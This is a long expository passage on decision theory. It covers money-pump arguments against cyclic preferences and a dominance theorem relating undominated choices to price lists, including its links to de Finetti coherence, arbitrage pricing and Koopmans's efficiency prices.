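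2. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The irrational refusal would then have to be the second one, so the agent, still rational, would take B. Knowing this at the first offer, it would be choosing between A⁻ and B, and refusing A⁻ would be irrational. So it can't be rational to refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that the same proof fails for the persistent exploiter. We can prove that refusing the first trade leads to B, but not that accepting it leads to A⁻, because accepting might itself be irrational, and after an irrational step we can no longer assume that the agent will choose rationally.

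They also extend the Upfront pump so that the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. That offer is followed by a chain of others, each a cent cheaper than the one before, which repeats the cycle many times and ends with C for one cent. The agent must be willing to pay an extra cent for each step up the cycle, however much it has already paid. That is a strong condition, since losing a million dollars could easily change someone's preferences about oranges. But the argument doesn't need a large loss. Gustafsson notes that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

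An agent with fixed exchange rates is easier to exploit. In Tom Dougherty's "deluxe" pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss in an appendix, the agent starts with all three options at once, say 5 oranges, 24 plums and 11 apples. The exploiter offers 11 apples for 5 oranges, 24 plums for 11 apples, and 5 oranges for 24 plums and a penny. At the agent's rates, each trade is an improvement whether or not it makes the other two, so looking ahead gives it no reason to refuse any of them. If it makes all three, it ends up with the fruit it started with and a penny less.

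Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider this pump less general than those designed for cycles of any kind. It requires goods that come in interchangeable units, and an agent whose desire for more of each good doesn't depend on how much it has. They also object that an agent's choice now might affect how rationally it chooses later. The requirements about goods and desires are no drawback here, because the loop test in its simplest form assumes both.

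### What the pumps assume

The agent must know the whole set-up from the start and be willing to pay something for whatever it strictly prefers. Without the second assumption, it could avoid the loss by never paying for anything, but then it's hard to say in what sense it prefers A to B. The smallest coin might be worth more to the agent than the difference between A and B, so *Money-Pump Arguments* replaces the payment with a small chance of having to pay. The exploiter then collects only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

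The argument requires an agent's preferences to stay fixed while the trades are being offered. Several critics have objected that people may change their minds. Gustafsson agrees that they may, but if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid paying, that supports the argument against those preferences.

The most disputed assumption, which Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, is that only the options still open matter to a choice. When the agent chooses between B and A⁻, for example, it makes no difference that A was available earlier. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticizes the arguments for relying on this assumption. It asks why an argument with such unrealistic assumptions should count as a good reason to reject cyclic preferences, though it doesn't defend them.

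With two more principles, we can conclude from the payment that the preferences are irrational. The first is that it's irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. The second is that if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, it's irrational to have them in every situation.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent could decide at the outset to turn down all three offers in the Upfront pump, and then stick to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this policy *resolute choice* and defended it in a 1990 book. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent surveys every outcome it could reach, picks one it considers worth choosing, and follows the path to it. It never picks A⁻, because it could also reach A. So it loses nothing, and McClennen could fairly claim that it does better by its own standards than an agent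 that only predicts its later choices.

Under this policy, the agent has to act against one of its preferences, whichever plan it adopts. To keep the oranges, it must refuse the 11 apples at the last offer, although it prefers them and knows that no more offers will follow. If it aims for the apples, it must first refuse the plums, which it prefers to the apples. If it aims for the plums, it must refuse to pay the penny, although it would rather pay than end up with plums.

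Gustafsson distinguishes several ways in which a plan might keep the agent from deviating. The agent might follow the plan against its preference at the time. He considers this irrational, because that preference is supposed to take account of everything the agent cares about. The agent made the plan to do better than it would have done without one, but that comparison is out of date by the last offer, when the agent is comparing 5 oranges with 11 apples. The plan might instead change the agent's preferences, but then they would no longer be cyclic. Or the plan might make the agent unable to deviate, which Gustafsson finds hard to reconcile with our experience that we can usually break our plans. If the agent could bind itself, that would be an extra option at the start, and we could describe a different case in which binding itself isn't worth it.

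Rabinowicz rejects this last argument. He writes that a resolute agent, unlike a robot, still faces each offer and could accept it, so supposing that it won't doesn't change the decision problem. But he doesn't think that rationality requires resoluteness. He treats it as a form of self-control that people have to different degrees, and recommends that an agent consider only the plans it expects to carry out. On this view, an agent with good self-control can avoid the Upfront pump, while one without it pays the penny but may still be choosing rationally at each moment.

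Resolute choice also requires an option worth planning for, but every option in a cycle is worse, by the agent's own ranking, than some other option in it. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if the agent can still judge some of the options worth choosing from the full set, and *vicious* if it can't, in which case no plan is justified.

### Counting the outcome as a different one

Perhaps "A⁻ when I could have kept A for free" is a different outcome from A⁻. Someone can prefer 5 oranges less a penny to 24 plums, yet prefer the plums if ending up with the oranges less a penny would mean she had been made a fool of. If so, she refuses the first offer in the Upfront pump, and her preferences among fully described outcomes may contain no cycle.

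Some redescriptions of this kind are clearly legitimate. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, because staying at home is then two different outcomes.

Without some limit on how we redescribe outcomes, though, we could make any pattern of choices consistent. Gustafsson's limit is that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He then argues that it's irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. When the agent in the standard pump reaches the last offer, it has already lost the chance to keep A for free. That chance is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the choice between B and A⁻.

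This case is harder to make for the Upfront pump, because at the first offer the agent still has A and has lost nothing yet. Gustafsson replies that the agent can predict that it won't keep A whatever it does now. If it refuses to pay, it can no longer be pumped, so it will follow its ordinary preferences and take B. It should therefore treat A as already lost. An agent that refuses anyway, to avoid being pumped, saves a penny but ends with plums that are worth one plum less to it than its oranges.

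Gustafsson acknowledges that he substantially restricts what an agent may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of choice wouldn't do. This weakens one attraction of the original claim about Alice, which assumed only that she wants more of each fruit. Someone who minds being exploited, and thinks this as reasonable as minding cowardice, can reject the restriction, and mathematics alone can't show that they are wrong to do so.

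### Refusing trades

The simplest defence is to refuse every trade. An agent that does this keeps A in all the pumps, pays nothing and needs no foresight. In the pumps, it makes the same choices as a resolute agent that has decided to keep A. But a general policy of refusing gives up far more than a plan for one set of offers, because the agent also turns down every good trade elsewhere. Even in the Upfront pump, the agent misses out on the 11 apples. The last offer has no catch, and an agent that refuses it isn't acting on its preferences.

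Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017) proposes a general approach to sequential choice that would make cyclic preferences immune to the newer pumps. Gustafsson responds to a defence called self-regulation, which is more selective than refusing every offer. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any step that might lead to an outcome it would never have picked from the full list. It would never pick A⁻ when A was on the list, so it refuses the first offer in the Upfront pump. If it otherwise follows its predictions, it then takes the plums and ends up slightly worse off, by its own ranking, than if it had paid.

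Gustafsson first points out that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too. He reports Ahmed's reply that even if the proof shows the agent to be irrational, the agent hasn't been exploited. Gustafsson considers this reply irrelevant because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational. But Ahmed's reply is a fair point for anyone concerned with the loss itself.

He also constructs a pump that works on this agent. The agent holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C, and can pay a small fee now to be left alone. If it doesn't, the exploiter waits for the draw and offers to exchange whatever the agent wins for the option it prefers to that one, at twice the fee. The agent would accept after any result, and so end up with equal chances of the same three options, less two fees. It would not have picked either course from the full list, so it can't use self-regulation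 to decide which to avoid. It pays one fee now rather than two later, even though it could have kept the ticket without paying anything.

### An exploiter nobody meets

People with mildly inconsistent tastes rarely meet someone who knows all their preferences, announces a series of offers in advance and then makes them. An agent that thinks such a meeting is very unlikely may see no reason to spend time and effort making its preferences consistent. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions two further reasons not to worry, both from Etchart: decent people wouldn't exploit one another, and competition between exploiters would drive down their profits. Gustafsson answers that not everyone is decent, and that the victims would lose their money however the exploiters divided it.

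His main answer is that the probability of exploitation doesn't matter. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to meet, so one possible situation in which she would be exploited is enough to show that her preferences are irrational. He says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects. This protects the argument from the complaint but limits what it can support. The argument gives an agent that never meets an exploiter no reason to expect losses from its preferences.

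### Does paying show that the preferences are irrational?

Rabinowicz invented the first pump that works on an agent with foresight, but he doubts that it proves cyclic preferences irrational. He thinks that also depends on the agent's grounds for its preferences, which can be good. He describes someone who compares 100 options in 100 respects. The second option beats the first in 99 respects, the third beats the second in 99, and so on up to the hundredth, but the first beats the hundredth in 99 respects. If she prefers whatever is better in an overwhelming majority of respects, her preferences are cyclic.

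Rabinowicz compares an agent with cyclic preferences to someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting a claim she now has good reason to believe. A bookmaker can sell her a bet on the claim for 15 today and buy it back for 10 once she has lost confidence. With a suitable side bet, the bookmaker gains whatever happens, and she can foresee this without being irrational. Rabinowicz recognises a weakness in the comparison, since an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect its judgement to deteriorate. He also compares the agent to a married couple who share their property but make separate decisions. An exploiter can lead them round a loop of trades even though each of them has orderly preferences.

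Gustafsson's reply to a similar argument also applies here. Two people can fall into such a trap because they want different things. But the agent in the Upfront pump has the same preferences at every offer and knows what it chose before, so its earlier and later selves should have no trouble cooperating. He concludes that the cycle is at fault, since nothing else prevents them from cooperating. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open.

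Even if paying is irrational, an agent that never pays may still have inconsistent preferences. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and found that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They needed further conditions to derive an ordering of the options.

An agent can also lose out when nobody takes anything from it. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In their version, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz replace the exploiter with someone generous, who offers the agent B for A, then C for B, then A with some extra money for C. The agent would refuse the last trade, because it prefers C even to A with the extra money. It would therefore refuse the second trade, which would leave it with C instead of B,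 and the first, which would leave it with B instead of A. It keeps A, although accepting all three trades would have given it A and the money, so its choices fail the dominance test.

Gustafsson doesn't count forgone gains of this kind as a sign of irrationality, because they can happen to anyone when the series of offers is endless. Suppose someone keeps offering you more money. You may stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must return it all and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you would have had more by stopping one offer later, so you forgo a sure gain however consistent your preferences are. This can't happen with a finite list of offers the agent knows in advance, because there is then a largest amount it can get, and an agent with consistent preferences can plan to take it.

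## Why does the lack of a price list mean that something was given up for nothing?

An agent with foresight can sometimes escape a pump, and most agents never encounter one, but they can still fail the dominance test. By the *dominance theorem*, an agent fails this test if no price list fits its answers to a set of offers, because different answers would have left it with more of at least one thing and no less of anything else.

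### Two versions of the theorem

Suppose an agent receives a finite number of offers, accepts some and refuses the rest. Each offer is a list of gains and losses, so Alice's first trade, in which she loses 8 apples and gains 2 oranges, is (−8, 2). We assume that the agent could have taken any fraction of any offer, and that each offer was available regardless of what the agent did with the others. A *rearrangement* undoes some fraction of each accepted trade and takes some fraction of each refused one, where each fraction can be anything from none to all.

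As before, prices fit the agent's answers if no accepted trade loses value at those prices and no refused trade would have gained value. In each version of the theorem, exactly one of two things is true.

| Version | Either prices fit that are | Or some rearrangement gives |
|---|---|---|
| First | never negative, and not all zero | more of every good |
| Second | all positive | more of some good and less of none |

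The versions give different results when a good can have a price of zero. Suppose someone who likes apples and oranges refuses a free apple and gets no other offer. No rearrangement gives him more of both fruits, since nobody offered him an orange. The first version therefore implies that some prices fit his choice, and prices of 0 for an apple and 1 for an orange do. But he likes apples, so he can't value them at nothing. No positive prices fit his choice, so the second version correctly implies that he gave up an apple for nothing.

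A price list has only positive prices, so the second version matters for most purposes. The first gives a stronger conclusion when even allowing zero prices doesn't help. The rule in the Arbital essay is the second version.

Whichever alternative is true, it's easy to confirm. To check a set of prices, we value each offer at those prices and look at the signs. To check a rearrangement, we add up the fruit. *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) describes the prices as a certificate. Once we have them, we know that no rearrangement helps, without having to search through them all.

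### Rearranging Alice's trades

Alice's first two trades imply inconsistent exchange rates, so the only prices that fit both trades are zero for each fruit. By the first version, she could have had more of both fruits.

| Change | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Undo 40% of the first trade | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| Undo half of the second | −1 | +0.5 |
| Undo half of the third | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +0.7 | +0.2 |

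If she had traded less each time, she would have finished with 5.7 apples and 1.2 oranges instead of 5 and 1. Undoing part of a trade amounts to reversing that part at the same rate. For the first trade, she sells 0.8 of an orange at 4 apples per orange and gets 3.2 apples. For the other two, she buys a total of one orange at rates of 2 and 3 apples per orange, and gives 2.5 apples.

Many other fractions would also give her a gain. If she undoes 80% of the first trade and all of the other two, she gains twice as much, 1.4 apples and 0.4 oranges. If she keeps undoing all of the last two, she can choose which fruit to gain by changing how much of the first she undoes. Undoing 62.5% of the first trade gains her 0.75 oranges and no apples, and undoing all of it gains her 3 apples and no oranges.

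If the same three offers had come ten times, she wouldn't have needed to divide any trades. She could have refused the first offer four times and each of the others five times, and ended up with 7 more apples and 2 more oranges than if she had always accepted. This works for any record in which all the quantities are whole numbers or fractions. Ball's proof remains valid if we allow only fractions, so some rearrangement uses only fractions of trades, and repeating the offers enough times turns these into whole trades.

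Alice can also gain without changing her answer to the third offer. Undoing a third of her first trade and all of her second gives her two thirds of an apple and a third of an orange. In general, if any rearrangement gives a gain, there is one that changes no more decisions than there are goods. This is because, with more decisions than goods, some weighted sum of the changes comes to zero, so we can shift the fractions without affecting the total until one of them reaches zero. If this pushes another fraction above one, we scale them all down. So with two fruits we can find any fault by checking decisions singly and in pairs, but with three fruits we may need to check three decisions together. For example, the agent that turned 5 plums into 4 made three trades, and each pair of them fits some price list.

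### Why one or the other must be true

The two alternatives can't both be true. Suppose some prices fit and some rearrangement gives more of every good. The extra goods have a positive total value at those prices, because no price is negative and at least one is positive. But the rearrangement consists entirely of undoing trades that broke even or gained and taking trades that wouldn't have gained. None of these steps can add value at those prices, so the extra goods can't have a positive total value.

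The harder part is to show that prices exist whenever no rearrangement gives more of every good. With two fruits, we can graph the argument, with changes in apples on one axis and changes in oranges on the other.

1. For each decision, plot the change that would come from reversing it completely. For Alice's first trade, this is the point (8, −2).
2. Mark every point that we can reach by adding up these changes in any amounts from zero upwards. With two fruits, the marked region is usually a wedge with its tip at zero. It includes amounts above 100%, which no rearrangement can use, but this does no harm. If such a combination gives more of every good, so does a scaled-down copy.
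3. Mark also the region of gains, where both fruits increase.
4. If no rearrangement gives more of both fruits, the two regions don't overlap. Neither has dents or holes, so we can draw a straight line with one region on each side. This is the *separating hyperplane theorem*, in which a plane takes the place of the line for three goods, and a hyperplane for more.
5. The slope of the line gives an exchange rate between the fruits, and so a pair of prices, not both zero. At these prices, no point in the wedge is worth more than any point in the region of gains.
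6. No point in the wedge has a positive value. If one did, we could multiply it until it was worth more than some particular gain. So reversing any decision adds no value, which is what it means for the prices to fit.
7. No price is negative. The wedge includes the point of no change, which is worth zero, so every gain is worth zero or more. If apples had a negative price, a gain of many apples and a sliver of orange would be worth less than zero.

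If Alice had sold her two oranges for 5 apples each, reversing the purchase would give the point (8, −2), reversing either sale would give (−5, 1), and the wedge between these points would miss the region of gains. The line for a rate of 4.5 apples per orange, or any other rate from 4 to 5, would then separate the wedge from that region. With the trades she actually made, the wedge covers the whole region of gains, so no line can separate them.

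For the second version, the region of gains must include its edges, where one fruit increases and the other stays the same. The two regions now touch at zero, and the line between them could run along an axis, which would give one of the fruits a price of zero. To prevent this, we keep only a slice of the region of gains, the points where the gains add up to exactly 1. If some rearrangement gives more of one good and less of none, a multiple of it lies in this slice. If no rearrangement does this, the slice and the wedge don't meet, and we can draw the line between them with a gap on either side. Every point in the slice then has a positive value, including one apple by itself and one orange by itself, so both prices are positive. Border (2020) uses the same slice in *Inequalities and alternatives* to prove a closely related theorem.

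We can rely on the gap only because the number of offers is finite. Suppose Alice refuses to give a whole orange for an apple, or half an orange, or a third, and so on without end. Every rearrangement requires her to give up a little orange, so none gives her something for nothing. But no list of positive prices fits these refusals, because an apple with any positive price is worth more than a small enough piece of orange.

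Ball's proof uses algebra instead of a picture, removing the unknowns one at a time from the conditions until either a solution or a contradiction appears. Let a and o be the prices of an apple and an orange. Alice's first trade requires 2o ≥ 8a, and her second requires 2a ≥ o. Adding the first condition to twice the second gives 0 ≥ 4a, which is impossible if apples have a positive price. The multipliers, 1 and 2, are also the proportions in which Alice should have reversed her trades. If she undoes half of the first and all of the second, she gains 2 apples and keeps the same number of oranges.

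### The lemmas behind it

Mathematicians call results of this kind *theorems of the alternative*. The theorems differ in which gain they rule out and in whether the agent can adjust each trade in one direction or both. If Alice accepted an offer in full, she could only have traded less, whereas someone who took half of it could have traded more or less.

| Each trade can change in | No rearrangement gives more of every good | No rearrangement gives more of some good and less of none |
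|---|---|---|
| One direction | Ville: prices never negative, not all zero | Tucker: prices all positive |
| Both directions | Gordan: as above, and every trade breaks even | Stiemke: as above, and every trade breaks even |

The table's entries are the prices that must then exist. Gordan published his theorem in 1873 and Stiemke published his in 1915, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Motzkin transposition theorem*. Ville is the French mathematician who later banned cycles of small trades. All four entries are among the 60 special cases of Ball's theorem.

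Tucker's theorem, from 1956, gives more detail than the table because it applies to one good at a time. For each good, either some fitting set of prices gives it a positive price, or some rearrangement gives more of it and no less of anything else. The man who refused a free apple could have had more apples but not more oranges, so only apples have to be priced at zero. If no good can be increased without giving up some of another, each good has a fitting set of prices in which its price is positive. Adding these sets together gives prices that are all positive, which proves the second version again.

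### A loss that no pump can cause

The loop test is a special case of the second version, in which the only trades are those an agent accepts at its own rates. The dominance test also covers trades the agent refuses.

Suppose Ben sells an orange only for 3 apples or more, and buys one only for 1 apple or less. One stall offers him 2.5 apples for an orange, and another offers him an orange for 1.5 apples. He refuses both. If he had accepted both, he would have the same number of oranges and one more apple. If he had instead sold 80% of an orange at the first stall and bought a whole one at the second, he would have gained both half an apple and a fifth of an orange.

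No price list fits Ben's refusals, because the first implies that an orange is worth at least 2.5 apples to him and the second that it is worth at most 1.5. Yet nobody can pump him. He gives at most 1 apple for an orange and accepts no fewer than 3 for one, so a round of trades never leaves him with less than he had. His loss comes entirely from trades that he refuses, whereas a pump works through trades that the agent accepts.

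The gap between his buying and selling rates makes him lose out when he can buy an orange for less than he can sell one and both prices lie inside the gap. The gain he forgoes can approach, but not reach, 2 apples per orange, which is the width of the gap. The gap alone does no harm. If the stalls had offered him 1.5 apples for an orange and charged 2.5 for one, he could have refused both and given up nothing.

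As with Alice's two visits to the stalls, the missed apple counts against Ben only if he knew about both offers when he refused the first.

Although the loop test misses Ben's loss, the dominance test detects every successful pump. Anyone who loses goods to a round of trades, and so fails the loop test in practice, also fails the dominance test, because undoing all of those trades would return the lost goods.

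### Reversing bets instead of trades

The statistician Bruno de Finetti used a similar idea in 1937 to explain what probabilities are. We can treat a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't as two different goods. A person's bets are *coherent* if no combination of the bets she accepts is certain to lose money. By de Finetti's theorem, her bets are coherent exactly when some set of probabilities gives every bet she accepts an expected value of zero or more. This is the first version of the dominance theorem, restricted to accepted trades, with the probabilities as prices scaled to add up to 1. Nau and McCardle prove de Finetti's theorem with the lemma that Border attributes to Ville.

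Restricting the theorem to accepted trades makes no difference for de Finetti's agent, who names a single price at which she will either buy or sell. If Ben had named such a price, he couldn't have refused both stalls, because any price would have been low enough for him to sell an orange for 2.5 apples or high enough for him to buy one for 1.5. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) again drops this requirement, so a person can refuse both sides of a bet, and can therefore be coherent and still pass up a certain gain.

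Buehler (1976), in *Coherent Preferences*, comes closer to the dominance test. He calls a set of preferences incoherent if reversing some of them would increase utility whatever happens. If refusing a trade counts as preferring not to trade, reversing that preference means taking the trade, so the definition also covers missed gains. Buehler concludes that coherent preferences could always have come from some set of probabilities. He takes the utility of each result as given and derives the probabilities, whereas the dominance theorem starts with amounts of goods and derives their relative values. He found no single definition of coherence that covered every case that interested him, and no satisfactory theory for statistical models with continuous quantities.

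These results hold even if no one person made all the choices, so they also apply to groups, such as the married couple who share their property but decide separately. Nau and McCardle apply the same reasoning to players in a game. They imagine an observer who bets with all the players, and treat the group as irrational if its choices let her profit without risk, even if she couldn't do so by betting with any one player.

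### Markets with nothing free

In finance, the goods are money today and money in each possible future, and the offers are the market prices of assets such as stocks and bonds. An *arbitrage* is a combination of purchases and sales that brings in money today or in some possible future and never costs any. *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory* (Border 2016) allows traders to sell assets short, which means holding negative amounts of them. Every trade can therefore go in either direction, so the relevant lemma is Stiemke's.

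*Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* (Dybvig and Ross, 2003) explains the resulting *fundamental theorem of asset pricing*: a market has no arbitrage exactly when it has a positive linear pricing rule. Under such a rule, a dollar in each possible future has a positive price today, and an asset's price is the total value, at those prices, of what it pays in each future. HET Website's *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* gives a second part of the theorem, which links the absence of arbitrage to the existence of agents who want more money and are already doing as well as they can. Mark Rubinstein, who worked on the subject in the mid-1970s, credits Stephen Ross with the first completely clear statement and proof.

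Suppose a stock costs $1 and will pay $2 in a boom and $1 otherwise, and anyone can borrow without interest. Someone who borrows a dollar to buy the stock will be a dollar ahead in a boom and even otherwise. This is an arbitrage, and the only prices that fit give a dollar in a boom no value today, so they can't all be positive. Finance rules this out because it requires the second version of the theorem, but de Finetti required only the first. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006) point out in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, he ruled out only a certain loss of some positive amount, so a person may call a gamble fair even if the best she can do is break even. She could therefore sell this stock for $1 and remain coherent.

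In a 2019 LessWrong post, *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, John Wentworth proposed that this theorem explains why an agent should value an uncertain prospect by a weighted sum. Two other kinds of argument for expected utility leave this unexplained. Arguments against circular preferences lead only to a ranking of guaranteed outcomes. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that are sure to lose, show that the weights an agent gives to uncertain outcomes must behave like probabilities, but not why the agent should use a weighted sum.

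His informal proof compares the number of assets with the number of possible outcomes. We can expect to solve the equations for an arbitrage if there are enough assets, and for the weights otherwise. He acknowledges that these weights might be negative, and relies on the Dutch book arguments to rule this out. Counting equations isn't enough by itself. Suppose the stock pays $2 in a boom and $1.50 otherwise. The equations then have a solution, with weights of −1 for a boom and 2 for the alternative, but anyone who borrows to buy the stock gains either way. The separating line avoids this problem because it gives weights that are never negative.

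Wentworth is right that the theorem yields a weighted sum, but the sum is of amounts of money and the weights are prices. Nau and McCardle interpret each weight as the probability of an outcome multiplied by how much an extra dollar would matter in that outcome. An agent's trades may fit such a sum without revealing how likely the agent thinks a boom is.

### Prices without a market

The economist Tjalling Koopmans found the same connection in production. In his model, an activity turns some goods into others in fixed proportions, as baking turns flour and labour into bread. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, calls a plan efficient if no other attainable plan dominates it. For every efficient plan, he showed, there are prices with the following properties:

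- No activity makes a profit, and every activity in use breaks even.
- Every final good has a positive price.
- No primary good, such as land or labour, has a negative price, and any that the plan doesn't use up has a price of zero.

The converse is also true, so any attainable plan with such prices is efficient.

Suppose a workshop has 12 hours of labour. It can bake a loaf in 1 hour, knit a sock in 2, or bake a loaf by an old method in 3. If an hour and a loaf are each worth 1 and a sock is worth 2, knitting and the faster baking break even, while the old method loses 2 on every loaf. Any plan that spends all 12 hours on knitting and the faster baking is efficient, whatever mix of loaves and socks it produces.

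An activity that the plan doesn't use corresponds to a refused trade, which must not offer a gain. An activity in use must break even, because the planner could run it a little more or a little less. Koopmans's result goes further than the dominance theorem in one respect, because he compares a plan with everything that the technology and resources allow, while the theorem compares an agent's choices only with other answers to the offers it received.

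These prices come from the technology and the requirement that nothing goes to waste, and they don't depend on anyone buying or selling. Koopmans gives the example of a railway deciding where to send its empty cars. No market quotes a price for having an empty car in one town instead of another, but an efficient schedule implies such prices. Koopmans notes in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had found prices of this kind in 1939, in a booklet on planning production that remained unknown in the West for about twenty years. Kantorovich first called them "resolving multipliers". They describe the trade-offs within an efficient plan, whether a market or a planner produced it.

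Koopmans assumed that all goods are perfectly divisible and that an activity can run at any scale in the same proportions. He warned that his model therefore can't handle problems in which indivisible goods or economies of scale are important.

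## Which assumptions does the dominance theorem need?

The dominance theorem assumes that goods are divisible, so Koopmans's warning about indivisible goods applies to it too. The theorem also assumes that the agent wants more of every good, that it could have combined its answers in any way, that it had the same information throughout, and that we have listed the right goods. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent can choose sensibly and still fit no price list, so a missing price list doesn't show that it gave something up for nothing.

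### Wanting more of each good

A commenter on the Arbital essay points out that Alice's three trades make sense if she dislikes fruit, for example if an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7.

| Step | Apples | Oranges | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | −23 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | −21 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | −17 |

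If both fruits are a burden, the limits that her trades place on the value of an orange all reverse. An orange must then be at least 2 times, at least 3 times and at most 4 times as bad as an apple. Any figure from 3 to 4 meets all three limits, so every trade is an improvement under the commenter's values, which give 3.5.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that Alice wants more of each fruit. If she dislikes fruit, we can treat each apple she gets rid of as a gain. The theorem then applies, and Alice passes the dominance test.

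Her three trades can't show whether she likes fruit, but one more choice could. If she also accepted a free apple, apples couldn't have a negative price, and the only prices that fit all four decisions would be zero for both fruits. Letting her throw fruit away would be just as informative, because someone who dislikes fruit should discard all of it. An empty basket is worth 0 to her, while her final basket is worth −17.

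People want some goods only up to a point. If Alice has 10 apples and room for 6, she may give 4 away without losing anything she cares about, even though no positive price for apples is consistent with the gift. John Wentworth, who compared the theorem on asset prices with arguments for expected utility, notes that an agent needn't want a resource for its own sake, as long as it can exchange the resource for something it does want. If Alice could have sold the 4 apples, giving them away was wasteful. The assumption that more of a good is always better is therefore safest for goods like money, which people can exchange for many other things.

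### Trades that can't be divided

Suppose an agent must choose 10 apples, 10 oranges, or 4 of each. The mixed bundle is undominated, because each of the others has fewer of one fruit. But no prices make it the most valuable of the three. If an apple costs at least as much as an orange, 10 apples are worth more than the mixed bundle, and if an orange costs more, 10 oranges are worth more than it.

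An agent can still have a good reason to pick (4, 4). For example, an agent might value a bundle at √apples + √oranges, so the rate at which it would trade apples for oranges depends on how many of each it has. It then values (4, 4) at 4 and each of the other bundles at about 3.2. Its choice isn't wasteful, because it maximizes this utility function, even though no fixed prices for apples and oranges would explain it.

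If the agent can also take half of each of the other two bundles, it can get (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). It then chooses (5, 5), with a value of about 4.5. This choice fits a price list in which each fruit has a price of 1, because every mixture of the extreme bundles is then worth 10 and (4, 4) is worth 8.

The proof of the dominance theorem needs the set of bundles to be *convex*, meaning that it includes every mixture of any two bundles in it, in order to draw the separating line. A set that is not convex can have a dent, and an undominated bundle such as (4, 4) can lie in the dent, where every straight line through it cuts through the set.

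The same thing can happen with all-or-nothing offers. Suppose Alice has 10 apples, buys an orange for 4 of them at one stall, and refuses three oranges for 6 apples at another. Her purchase implies that an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her refusal that it is worth at most 2. Yet no other combination of these offers would have given her more of one fruit without leaving her with less of the other.

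| Answers | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one orange, refuses three (her choice) | 6 | 1 |
| Refuses both offers | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses one orange, buys three | 4 | 3 |
| Buys at both stalls | 0 | 4 |

No alternative gives her at least as much of both fruits. If the second stall had been willing to split its offer, she could have bought 2 oranges there for 4 apples and finished with 6 apples and 2 oranges.

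### Why many small choices are nearly divisible

Indivisibility matters much less when an agent makes many choices. Suppose an agent chooses 101 times between 10 apples, 10 oranges, and a mixed bundle of 4 of each, and keeps everything it picks. If it takes the mixed bundle twice, it gets 8 of each fruit, but it could have had 10 of each by taking the apples once and the oranges once. So an agent that wastes nothing takes the mixed bundle at most once, and at least 100 of its 101 choices fit a price list on which the fruits cost the same.

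The general result is the *Shapley–Folkman theorem*. Suppose an agent makes many separate choices and, for now, can mix the options within each one. The theorem implies that the agent can reach any total that mixing allows while mixing in no more choices than there are goods. In all its other choices, it can take one option whole.

For offers that an agent accepts or refuses, the proof uses the method we used to find a gain for Alice by changing no more decisions than there are fruits. As long as a rearrangement splits more offers than there are goods, we can shift the fractions without changing the total until one of those offers is no longer split.

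The size of the offers limits how much indivisibility can matter. Suppose Alice answers 1,000 offers, and no offer moves more than 3 apples or 3 oranges. With two fruits, she can reach the total of any divisible rearrangement by splitting at most two offers. If she rounds each of those fractions to the nearest whole, each rounding changes her total of either fruit by at most 1.5, so both together change it by at most 3. If a divisible rearrangement would have given her 10 more of each fruit, one made of whole trades would therefore have given her at least 7 more of each.

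The limit stays at 3 even if she gets a million offers, provided they are no larger. Now suppose no rearrangement of whole trades would have given Alice more of both fruits. Then no divisible rearrangement would have given her more than 3 extra of both, and we can again draw a line that gives us prices, with neither negative and not both zero. The answers that don't fit these prices lose her, in total, no more than the value of 3 apples and 3 oranges. That loss is small after 1,000 offers but could be large after two.

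So the price list describes an unwasteful agent well when it makes many small trades, but is a poor guide to a single large choice. Someone choosing one of three houses can reasonably take the one with a medium-sized garden and a medium-length commute, even if it isn't the best option at any exchange rate between garden size and commute length. She can't combine parts of the other two houses, or buy many houses and average the results.

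### Answers the agent couldn't have combined

A rearrangement also assumes that the agent could have changed its answer to one offer without losing access to another. Ben missed a free apple by refusing to trade at two stalls. But suppose the stalls are on opposite sides of town and both close at noon, so he can reach only one. His two refusals still fit no price list, but he hasn't missed a free apple. He could have traded an orange for apples or apples for an orange, but not both.

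The standard money pump also breaks this assumption, because the offers end as soon as the agent refuses one. An agent that refuses the first trade is never offered the third. In such cases we need to compare complete plans that the agent could have followed, because we can't freely combine its answers to individual offers.

### Learning something between two trades

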